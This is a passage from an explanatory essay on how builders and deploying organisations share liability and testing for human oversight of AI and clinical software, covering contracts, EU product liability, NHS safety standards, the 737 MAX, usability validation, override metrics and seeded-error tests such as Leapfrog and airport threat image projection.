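Raising the builder's share slightly, to 30%, makes things worse because neither side then invests. The staffing organisation stops because it would save only 28 by investing alone. The builder would save only 21 even if the staffing organisation invested, so it doesn't invest either.

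| Builder's share of the harm | Who invests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Staffing organisation only | 10 |
| 25% to 43% | Neither | 0 |
| 43% to 57% | Both or neither | 50 or 0 |
| 57% to 75% | Neither | 0 |
| Over 75% | Builder only | 10 |

Between 43% and 57%, a meeting might be enough, because if each side promises to invest and believes the other, neither has a reason to break its promise. Outside that range, at least one side would save money by breaking its promise, so somebody has to check that both sides invest.

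If each improvement cost 40 instead of 30, no split of the harm would lead both sides to invest. Making both improvements would still produce a net gain of 30, but each side would have to bear at least 57% of the harm for its own improvement to pay off, and the two shares would add up to 114%. Holmström proved more generally that when partners divide exactly what they jointly produce and nobody can observe their individual efforts, no division gives all of them the right incentive. One solution is to make the payments add up to more than the harm, for example by having one side compensate the victim and the other pay the same amount into a public fund. But both sides would then have a strong reason to hide accidents.

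### What a court would need to see

A different rule makes a careless side bear the whole loss if the other side was careful, and splits the loss equally in all other cases. If both sides invest, each pays 30 for its improvement and 5 for the remaining harm, or 35 in total. If only one invests, it pays 30 and the other pays 80. If neither invests, each pays 60. Investing is now cheaper whatever the other side does, so the only stable outcome is that both invest.

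To apply this rule, a court has to establish the size of the loss, what a careful builder and a careful employer would have done, and whether each did it. It also needs evidence of how the alert looked that day, which version of the software was running and how many patients the nurse had. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that outsiders can see procedures, such as whether an employer assigned and trained an overseer, but these are a poor guide to whether the overseer can really overrule the system.

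Liability can give the builder a reason to take care even if the court sometimes misses carelessness. Suppose the builder normally bears 20% of the harm, and bears all of it only if the court recognises that the builder alone was careless. A careless builder pays 80 if the court catches it and 16 if not, while a careful one pays 32. Taking care is therefore cheaper if the court catches carelessness more than a quarter of the time. This assumes that the court never blames a careful builder by mistake. Such mistakes would reduce the reward for taking care.

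The careless side also has to be able to pay. If the expected harm of 80 is a 1% chance of losing 8,000, and the vendor has only 1,600, the vendor bears at most 20% of the harm, whatever the court orders. Insurance can cover the rest, but Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

### Contracts that protect the vendor

Health software contracts have often left the vendor that built the product with almost no liability. Under a "hold harmless" clause, a customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for harm, even if the product contributed to it. In 2009 Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and David Kreda, a software designer, described such terms in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and, according to Penn Medicine, concluded that vendors were virtually "liability-free".

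Vendors justified these terms with the "learned intermediary" doctrine, arguing that they can't practise medicine, so clinicians should be responsible for spotting errors in the software. Clinicians sometimes do spot them, as when a trauma team noticed that one product was miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls. But other products confused kilograms with pounds when working out doses, or wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. Doctors can't respond to a warning the software has removed, and giving them more time doesn't fix the vendor's code.

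Koppel and Kreda objected to blanket clauses that protected vendors even when clinicians had followed the instructions scrupulously. They accepted that vendors shouldn't be liable for misuse, or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance, and they wanted to preserve the incentive to innovate.

Most of these contracts also stopped hospitals from disclosing software problems, even to other customers. This weakens another incentive to take care, because problems are less likely to hurt a vendor's reputation if customers can't tell each other about them. CAP Today's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011) reports that the American Medical Informatics Association later called hold harmless clauses unethical. In 2016 the US Congress addressed part of the secrecy problem in the 21st Century Cures Act, which bars developers of certified health record software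 from restricting what customers say about its usability and security.

Contracts for AI tools raise the same questions about liability. According to Medical Economics (2026), many medical practices sign without a clear answer to what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to a clinical error. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* explains that vendors may resist a broad indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's losses), particularly if they use the customer's data to improve models for others. Hospitals also have little guidance from the courts. Guha and Mello reviewed 803 cases but studied only 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside health care.

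Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks hospitals have strong bargaining power because many vendors want to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, she advises hospitals to make developers bear a fair share of liability and to negotiate around disclaimers that shift it to users. This is good advice for protecting a hospital's budget, but its effect on safety is less certain, because raising the builder's share from 20% to 30% in the worked example stops both sides from investing.

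A contract can avoid this problem by also specifying what each side must do. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) includes access to performance data, notice if performance declines, audit rights and the customer's approval of significant changes to the algorithm. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds access to version histories and logs, and the right to pause the tool or return to an earlier version. These terms would give a court much of the evidence it needs to judge whether the vendor took care. They would provide less evidence about the hospital, so a balanced contract would also require the hospital to record staffing levels and training.

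### Would bigger penalties work?

A contract could also set a penalty in advance that is larger than the loss. Bauer uses a model to examine whether such penalties could show customers that a provider has capable people ready to step in when its AI fails. Customers can't inspect this capability directly, but a provider without it would have to pay out more often, so promising a large payment is some evidence that a provider has it.

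The payment has to be larger than the loss because customers can't prove every failure. Suppose a customer could normally prove 85% of failures. If the system that checks the work relies on the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, the two may make the same mistakes. In Bauer's model, if this overlap lowers that percentage by 40%, the customer can prove only 0.85 × (1 − 0.4) = 51% of failures. The payment must then be at least 1 / 0.51, or 1.96 times the loss, to compensate the customer on average. If better records let the customer prove 80% of failures, a payment of 1.25 times the loss would be enough.

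The provider must be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. American courts compare an agreed penalty with the expected or actual loss. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a "legitimate interest", which can justify a penalty larger than the loss. Bauer treats four times the loss as the English ceiling.

In the model, courts treat human oversight as a legitimate interest only if penalty contracts succeed in supporting it. If people expect courts to enforce only small penalties, these contracts don't work, courts see no interest to protect, and penalties stay small. If people expect large penalties, the contracts work and courts keep enforcing large penalties. For England, the tipping point is an expected penalty of 1.77 times the loss. If providers lose their insurance and can pay only 1.5 times the loss, expectations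 fall below the tipping point in the third period and don't recover when the insurance returns.

A computer proof checker has verified the core of Bauer's mathematics, so that part follows from its assumptions, but the assumptions are much less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest in this sense. The English ceiling comes from a dispute about default interest at four times the standard rate, a very different subject from medical alerts. Bauer calibrated the model rather than estimating it from contract data, and the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 under other plausible settings.

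The model also has one provider and one customer, and the customer does no oversight work. The model therefore can't show how to divide a penalty between a builder and a staffing organisation. Even if Bauer is right about the trap, companies may be able to avoid it cheaply. Penalty rules apply to payments for breaking a contract, so a hospital could instead pay a lower basic fee and a bonus for each year in which the vendor meets agreed standards. Bauer estimates that the trap costs no more than drafting such alternatives. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which may have a commercial interest in the subject.

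### The EU's new rules on defective products

A contract between a vendor and a hospital doesn't bind the patient. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules will cover products that go on the market after that date. The rules treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

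The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Bauer points to its disclosure duties and its presumptions of defect and causation, which manufacturers can try to rebut. One presumption covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with problems of evidence, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025.

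Under Article 13, a vendor can't reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the harm. If a defective alert and an overworked nurse together injure a patient, the vendor can't pay the patient less by arguing that the nurse should have caught the error. It can reduce its liability only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was at fault. This removes one of the main advantages a vendor gets from having a human in the loop.

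The vendor may still argue that the product wasn't defective, because its instructions called for a nurse to check each alert. Under the directive, courts must consider the instructions as well as reasonably foreseeable use. A patient could reply that use by tired nurses is foreseeable. The directive's recitals partly support this reply, since they state that warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

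If the vendor paid for everything and could recover nothing from the hospital, the hospital would again have too little incentive to take care. In the worked example, a builder that bears all the harm invests, the staffing organisation doesn't, and the net gain is 10. National law may let the vendor recover part of the money from a negligent hospital, and the patient may be able to sue the hospital directly for negligence. The directive does more to ensure that the patient is compensated than to make both sides take care. It prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract, but it leaves the final split between the vendor and the hospital largely to national law and their contract, so an indemnity could put most of the cost back on the hospital.

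It also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination alone isn't covered, so a rejected job applicant would need a different legal basis for a claim, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Does Meta answer for a contractor's moderators?

Courts in Kenya have considered whether a platform can be responsible for how a contractor treats the people who oversee its software. Sama, an outsourcing firm, employed moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts for Meta. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta over pay, working conditions and mental health support. Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya and that the Kenyan courts had no power over it. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case.

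Other moderators sued after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and dismissed them. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya made an interim ruling that Meta was their principal employer and Sama was its agent, because the work was Meta's, the moderators did it in Meta's digital workspace, and Meta set their performance standards. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases, so both cases could continue.

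These rulings left open whether Meta must pay. The June 2023 reasoning matters to anyone who designs an oversight interface because it treats control over the screen and the standards as evidence of being an employer. If that view prevails, a platform that saves money on counselling by using a contractor may still have to pay for the resulting harm. Changes like those in the Scola settlement would also depend less on a platform's willingness to settle.

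A platform might respond by controlling its contractors less. That could help moderators if the contractors lowered their targets, but the platform could also stop checking on the moderators' working conditions. The reasoning is hard to apply to hospitals, since a software vendor doesn't commission the nurses' work or set their targets.

### England's paired safety standards

Liability mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt. England's health service tries to make both sides assess the risks beforehand through a pair of standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care providers that deploy it.

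Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a health professional with training in digital safety, to oversee the work. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how serious each hazard is, reduces the risks and presents its evidence in a "clinical safety case report". It can use the same safety case for all its customers. Each hospital must then make its own assessment, covering its staff, working practices and other software. It must also cover the product's launch, updates and retirement.

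The standards also connect the two assessments. If a manufacturer can't reduce a risk enough by itself, it can transfer a safety measure to the hospital, but it must tell the hospital. According to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), the manufacturer must share its safety case report, and the hospital must assess and implement the transferred measures. For example, a sepsis vendor might record the hazard that too many false alarms could cause nurses to miss a real one, and transfer the choice of alert threshold to the hospital. The hospital would then have to record who chose the threshold and how many alerts the ward could handle, which would have answered the question Epic and its customers disagreed about.

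The standards do not cover some AI tools. Shahidipour explains that they apply to medical software that is part of a wider health IT system, but not to standalone medical software, even if a hospital uses it.

Very few products have both documents. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 health service organisations. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Fewer organisations could say which safety documents they held:

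| Safety case on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because each comes from a slightly different set of organisations. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the products had both documents. Only 13 organisations had both for every product they used, and the largest of these NHS trusts had 50 products.

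A product with a missing document may still be safe, and someone may have assessed it. One organisation said it didn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it didn't record whether they had. Oskrochi and colleagues didn't assess the documents' quality, and they know of safety cases that were barely altered templates or that nobody had updated, so having both documents doesn't prove that a product is safe. Some of the researchers also sell clinical safety services, so they could benefit from stricter enforcement.

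Many of the products without documents are old. A council of clinical safety officers argued that software that has run for years without trouble is probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for just as long. QRISK2, a tool for estimating the risk of heart disease, gave wrong scores in one record system for seven years, affecting more than 260,000 people.

Lack of staff is one likely reason for the gaps. According to BMJ Group, the researchers found in a follow-up study that organisations had the equivalent of about one full-time safety officer on average, and even that probably overstated the time available. The average organisation in the first study had 83 deployments, so one officer working 220 days a year would have less than three days for each. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective checks.

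Enforcement is weak too. Organisations currently need only "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, and in February 2026 it extended this power to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use it.

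The current standards date from 2018, and NHS England was consulting on a revision until 11 September 2026. Its earlier focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory but found gaps, including on AI, cooperation between organisations and monitoring after launch. In its questionnaire, NHS England asks whether the standards should cover accountability for risks that can transfer between systems. Better wording would help, but a hospital with three days per product would still struggle to do the work the standards require.

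### Training for one type of aircraft

In aviation, regulators set the minimum training that people need to use the equipment. A pilot of a large airliner needs a "type rating", a qualification for that type of aircraft. When a manufacturer introduces a new version, it proposes the extra training that pilots of the older version need. In the United States, a board at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluates the proposal and sets a minimum that each airline's training programme has to meet. The airline therefore doesn't have to work out for itself what "necessary" training means, whereas a deployer under the AI Act does.

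The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required training in a simulator, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the extra training short. MCAS was an automated system that could push the plane's nose down. During development Boeing made it more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but the FAA staff who decided on training still believed it worked only in rare, high-speed conditions. They approved a short computer course for pilots who already flew the older 737, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

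An airline could follow the approved training exactly and still have pilots who had never heard of MCAS. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

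Boeing had also relied on unrealistic assumptions about pilots. The EDPS describes an assumption that MCAS would handle structured tasks while pilots managed more complicated situations. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the existing procedure, but this was not enough to prepare them. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric controls for the tail, as the procedure required, but then couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

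Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after changes to the software and pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors instead of relying on one, activates only once each time they detect a problem, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. All MAX pilots must train in a simulator. Before approving this training, American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators tested it with airline pilots of varying experience. In 2020, Congress also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA, and told the agency to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond.

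Hospitals and employers could tie training to product versions, as aviation does, but would find it hard to copy the whole aviation system. Regulators can spend months on each type of airliner because there are few types, whereas an AI vendor may update its product several times a year. A less demanding rule would require new training only if an update changed what overseers see, what the AI can do without them or which errors they should expect. Someone other than the vendor would have to check the vendor's decision about whether an update requires training, since the vendor, like Boeing, would have a financial reason to call a change minor.

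## What can each organisation test on its own?

When a vendor changes an alert, it can test the new screen on volunteers, and the hospital can quiz its nurses about the change. Neither needs the other's permission, so these tests are much easier to arrange than one that involves both organisations. The tests each can run alone range from simple checklists to full experiments.

### From checklists to experiments

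Langer, Lazar and Baum (2026) ask in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* how to test whether an organisation complies with the AI Act's rules on oversight. They argue that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments on whether oversight works take a lot of resources and depend on the context.

A checklist drawn from Articles 14 and 26 of the Act might look like this:

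| Item | Evidence that would satisfy it | How oversight could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can override the output | A button on the screen | Managers discourage staff from using it |
| Overseers know about automation bias | A warning in the instructions | Staff read it once and carry on as before |
| Overseers have had training | Certificates | The course covered an older version |
| The deployer has assigned an overseer | A name on the rota | She has 240 cases to review that day |

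The items on the checklist establish only that something exists, not that anyone catches errors. A checklist is still a sensible place to start. If there is no override button, it's clear without an experiment that overrides won't work, and two inspectors will usually agree on whether the button is there.

In an experiment, overseers review a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and researchers count how many errors the overseers stop. This takes a lot of time if the conditions are realistic. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a participant has to review 200 to encounter 10 errors. At three minutes per output, that is 10 hours per person, or 150 hours for 15 people. Making half of the outputs wrong cuts the time to one hour per person, but participants will soon expect errors and may look harder than they would at work.

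The results are also hard to apply elsewhere. For example, nobody could use the mammography experiment to predict how many false alerts a night nurse will accept. Even a perfect experiment would need a pass mark. Langer and colleagues list hard-to-measure standards among the obstacles, and the Act's requirement of "effective" oversight is one such standard. The Act gives no figure for deciding whether stopping 81% of errors is enough.

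### What a builder can test before sale

Medical device makers have an established way to test whether people can use a product safely, called human-factors validation. The main references are the international standard IEC 62366-1 and guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2016. Together they lead a manufacturer through roughly these steps:

1. It describes the intended users, what they will do with the device and where they will use it.
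2. It identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm.
3. It tries out early designs on users and fixes the problems it finds.
4. It tests the final design on people who resemble the real users, doing realistic tasks in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and generally not the manufacturer's own employees. Their training should resemble what real users will get, with a gap before the test so that they have time to forget some of it.
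5. It investigates each serious mistake and decides whether a change to the design would prevent it.

For a sepsis alert, ward nurses and rapid response nurses would probably count as separate groups, so the vendor would need at least 30 participants. The tasks could include a correct alert, a false one, and a deteriorating patient whose score stays low. Builders of hospital software that isn't regulated as a medical device can use the same method.

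Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a confusing label misleads 10% of users, the chance that it will mislead at least one of 15 testers is 79%. If it misleads 1% of users, the chance is only 14%. Even if all 15 succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of all 15 succeeding. The FDA treats validation mainly as a way to discover why people make mistakes. A sample of this size suits that purpose, but it's too small to give a customer a reliable estimate of how many errors staff will catch.

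The FDA has since finalised guidance on what manufacturers should submit. Strochlic, a researcher at the consultancy Emergo by UL, explains that a submission must now justify how much evidence is appropriate given the risks, not just show that testing took place.

### Did vendors follow the rules?

American makers of health record software have had to do a version of this for years. To have a product certified, a vendor had to attest to user-centred design, which involves users throughout the process, according to Medical Xpress' *Lack of adherence to usability testing standards for electronic health record products* (2015). Healthcare Dive reported that the requirement covered eight functions, mostly related to medication, such as electronic prescribing and drug interaction checks.

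In 2015 Raj Ratwani, who later led the comparison of record systems at four health systems, and his colleagues examined the reports of 41 vendors whose products had passed certification. About a third of the vendors (34%) hadn't stated their design process, although certification required it. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* gives the figures on testing:

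- 63% of vendors tested fewer than the recommended 15 users;
- 17% used no physicians to test systems intended for physicians;
- 12% gave too little detail to tell whether physicians took part.

All of these products were certified, so whoever checked the reports had accepted them with the gaps, and certification meant less than it appeared to. Ratwani and colleagues suggested that poor adherence "may be a major factor" in how hard doctors find the software to use. That was a reasonable guess, but they examined vendors' paperwork and didn't measure whether products with better tests caused fewer mistakes. Some vendors may also have tested more than they reported.

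Later in 2015 the government set a minimum of 10 test participants for each function. This gave certifiers a clear number to enforce, though it was lower than the recommended 15. A test with 10 participants has a 65% chance of revealing a problem that affects a tenth of users.

Ten years later the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, proposed dropping the requirement altogether. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that vendors had widely adopted the practices, that few people used the published material and that the administrative costs were no longer justified. The 2015 study is too old to refute the first argument, but it counts against the second, because the researchers could find the gaps only by reading what vendors had reported.

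ONC seems to have changed its mind. Its final rule of October 2026 removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria but "held the line on usability" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

### Why the builder has to guess

A vendor that follows every step of human-factors validation still has to decide how busy its testers should be and how much training they should get, usually before it knows who will buy the product. Hospitals need such different alert thresholds that even the vendor of a widely used product can't know how many alerts a typical nurse will receive.

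The vendor could test several possibilities, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three workloads, two amounts of training and three alert thresholds make 18 combinations. With 15 nurses for each, the vendor would need 270 nurses, and the tests would still leave out night shifts and other sources of noise on the ward.

A wrong guess can do worse than inflate the results, because it can lead the builder to choose the wrong design. Suppose it compares a short summary with a full explanation, and the true shares of errors that reviewers catch are these:

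| | Five minutes per case | One minute per case |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 80% | 60% |
| Full explanation | 90% | 50% |

A builder that gives its testers five minutes will pick the full explanation over the summary. Its trial is sound and the result is correct for those testers, but a customer whose reviewers have one minute would have been better off with the summary.

The builder can at least state in the instructions what working conditions it guessed for its trial, such as four alerts an hour. A hospital whose nurses get 12 an hour will then know that the trial doesn't cover their workload, and can lower the number of alerts, add staff or ask for another test.

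American hospitals will soon lose their legal right to some of the other information they would need. Since January 2025, vendors of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended population, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. A hospital could use these facts to decide which patients and kinds of error to include in its own tests. The October rule ends this requirement and the vendor's duty to manage the tool's risks. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets its effective date at 60 days after publication, in late December. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in a contract, and large ones probably will.

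### What the staffing organisation can test

A hospital or employer knows its own workload and training, but it usually lacks a set of AI outputs that it knows to be wrong. Most of its tests therefore measure conditions for good oversight, such as knowledge and time.

The simplest test is a quiz after training. A nurse should know what the score means, which patients it handles badly and whom to call. The hospital can repeat the quiz three months later to see how much she has forgotten. But knowing about a weakness doesn't mean people will act on it, as the Joint Research Centre found with its warnings about bias.

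Review times are harder to fake. If it takes a minute to read a CV, a recruiter who rejects someone after five seconds can't have read it. A long review is weaker evidence, because she may have left her desk with the CV open. Averages can also mislead. A recruiter who spends 10 seconds on each of 90 CVs and eight and a half minutes on each of the other 10 averages one minute per CV, the same as a colleague who spends a minute on every CV. The employer should therefore look at the whole spread of times, which it may have to request from the builder if the builder keeps the log.

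A hospital can also test whether its nurses are able to act. Suppose it makes 20 unannounced practice calls on different shifts, and a doctor arrives in time after 16 of them. That is 80%, although with so few calls the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The hospital would still learn something that work on the screen could not reveal, and if all four failures happened at night, it would know to look at night shifts first.

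### What twenty overrides can mean

Many organisations also track how often staff override the system, because the software counts overrides automatically. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 outputs and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Needless overrides | 0 | 5 | 15 |
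| Total overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Team A is perfect, Team B misses 85% of the errors, and Team C catches every error, but three out of four of its interventions are wrong. A manager who sees only the last row can't tell the three teams apart.

The reason is that the total depends on three unknown quantities. If *E* is the number of wrong outputs, *h* the share of them that staff catch and *f* the share of correct outputs they needlessly reject, then out of 1,000 outputs:

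overrides = *E* × *h* + (1,000 − *E*) × *f*

For Team B, the total is 100 × 0.15 + 900 × 0.0056, or about 20. Many other combinations give the same total, so collecting more months of override data won't identify the right one.

Even a rough estimate of *E* helps. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, 20 overrides can have caught at most 20 of those errors, or 40%. A low override rate can therefore prove that oversight is poor, but never that it is good. A hospital could base its estimate on the vendor's stated accuracy, but that figure may be too high. Epic's original model did much worse at Michigan than in Epic's own figures.

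The employer can also have somebody recheck the decisions. Rechecking Team B's 20 overrides would show that five were needless, but would reveal none of the 85 missed errors, because those are all among the 980 outputs the team accepted. A random sample of 30 accepted outputs would have about a 94% chance of including at least one missed error. The checker still has to recognise the error, so it helps if she doesn't rely on the same screen as the team.

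If the software assigns cases at random, comparing reviewers' override rates is also useful. A reviewer who overrides 5 outputs in 1,000 and a colleague who overrides 40 are applying different standards to the same mix of cases. A manager can't tell from the figures which of them is right, but has good reason to go through some examples with both.

Any such review depends on what the log contains. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation. According to the post, many organisations could show six months later that she did so, but far fewer could show what was on her screen, which version of the model she was using or whether she could have intervened at that moment. The post offers no data for this comparison, but it's plausible because the builder is often the only one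 who can record those details.

### What remains untested when both sides pass

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sorts the influences on oversight into the design of the system, the individual overseer and the circumstances of the work. A builder can test the design, and a staffing organisation can check much of the rest. These separate tests do not measure how many of the system's real errors these particular overseers notice and correct, or how many correct outputs they reject, during a normal shift on this version of the interface as their employer has set it up.

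The other results can't show how many errors people notice. Suppose the builder has shown that its interface reveals 90% of errors, every nurse has passed the quiz, and the hospital's practice calls succeeded 80% of the time. If the two percentages hold for real errors on the ward, the nurses can stop at most 80% of them. They might stop none, because nobody knows how many of the revealed errors they notice. The quiz result doesn't narrow this range, because it is a share of nurses, not of errors. New York's bias audits can leave a similar gap in hiring when they cover the tool but not the recruiter.

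A test result can also go out of date without either organisation noticing. Suppose the builder releases a new version and tests it successfully on 15 new volunteers, while the hospital's nurses still hold valid certificates from last year's course. Both organisations have passed, but nobody has tested the new screen on nurses who are used to the old one. Langer and colleagues list the question of when to update compliance tests among the remaining difficulties, and it is harder to answer when the organisation that knows about the update doesn't employ the nurses.

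## What would a test of the whole arrangement look like?

A joint test would have the staffing organisation's own people use the builder's actual interface during their normal work, and count how many known errors they stop. Parts of this already happen on a large scale. American hospitals test software as they have configured it, and many airports test people while they work.

### Testing software as each hospital has set it up

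The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that large employers and other buyers of health care founded in 2000, runs a yearly test of the software that doctors use to order drugs. The software should warn doctors about problems such as a dose that is too high or a patient's allergy. These warnings come from fixed rules, not AI, but several organisations share the work in a similar way. One company supplies the record system, another often supplies the drug rules, and each hospital decides which alerts to switch on.

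Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe how the test works:

1. The hospital downloads a set of simulated patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them to its own record system as if they were real.
2. A clinician who knows the system orders drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, and experts based almost all of these on real cases in which patients were injured or died.
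3. The clinician notes whether the software gives a warning, blocks the order or does nothing.
4. The hospital enters these responses online and immediately gets a score, the percentage of dangerous orders that its software caught.

The test includes some harmless orders, so a hospital can't get a high score by claiming that its software warned about everything. Hospitals have six hours to finish, and most need two or three.

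The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018 the software caught 98% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. To meet the standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must have software that catches at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, and its doctors must enter at least 85% of drug orders through it. The share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026).

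Classen and colleagues also analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals and found that the choice of vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in scores. Adding hospital characteristics such as size, ownership and location brought this to 14.6%. The average score for a vendor's customers ranged from 53% to 67%, yet each leading vendor had at least one customer with a perfect score. Hospitals' decisions can't account for all of the remaining 85%, which also includes chance and other unmeasured factors. But the size of that remainder is consistent with the large differences that the usability study of four health systems found between hospitals with the same vendor.

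Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. They tested a set of drug rules called Medi-Span before any hospital had installed it, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores from 24% to 100%. Differences between the vendors of the hospitals' record systems explained only about 0.1% of the variation. In a later test, 16 hospitals in a single group, all with the same two vendors, scored between 26% and 89%.

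The 94% isn't a sensible target, because a hospital that switched on every alert would give its doctors too many warnings. Hospitals did better than the factory version in one category, catching 95% of orders to give a drug by the wrong route, compared with 50%. Some hospitals had removed the dangerous routes from the menu. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which gives them an interest in blaming low scores on local settings, but the range of scores among its customers is hard to explain otherwise.

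Leapfrog's test doesn't measure how doctors react to warnings. The clinician taking it knows that the patients are fictional and only has to record what appears on the screen. A hospital whose doctors dismiss every warning within a second could score 100%. The test does cover one cause of inattention. According to Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025), it now includes harmless drug combinations that shouldn't interrupt the doctor, because needless alerts wear people out.

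### Testing people while they work

Airports measure how screeners react to threats. Their X-ray systems occasionally add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. If the screener reports the item, the system displays a message that it was fictional, and she inspects the bag's image again without it. The system also notifies her if she misses the item.

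In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system added an image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners.

Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests. A screener whose score on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. This is some of the best evidence that seeded cases, which have known right answers and are mixed into real work, measure a skill that matters. But screeners found a larger share of projected images than of real items, so someone who scores 90% on projected images probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

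The airport data also had no usable false alarm rate, so a screener who rejected every bag would look perfect. The system counted rejected bags, but screeners had rejected many of them for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water.

Airports add fictional threats partly because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At the lower rate, they also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Doctors who screen for breast cancer have the same problem, since only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

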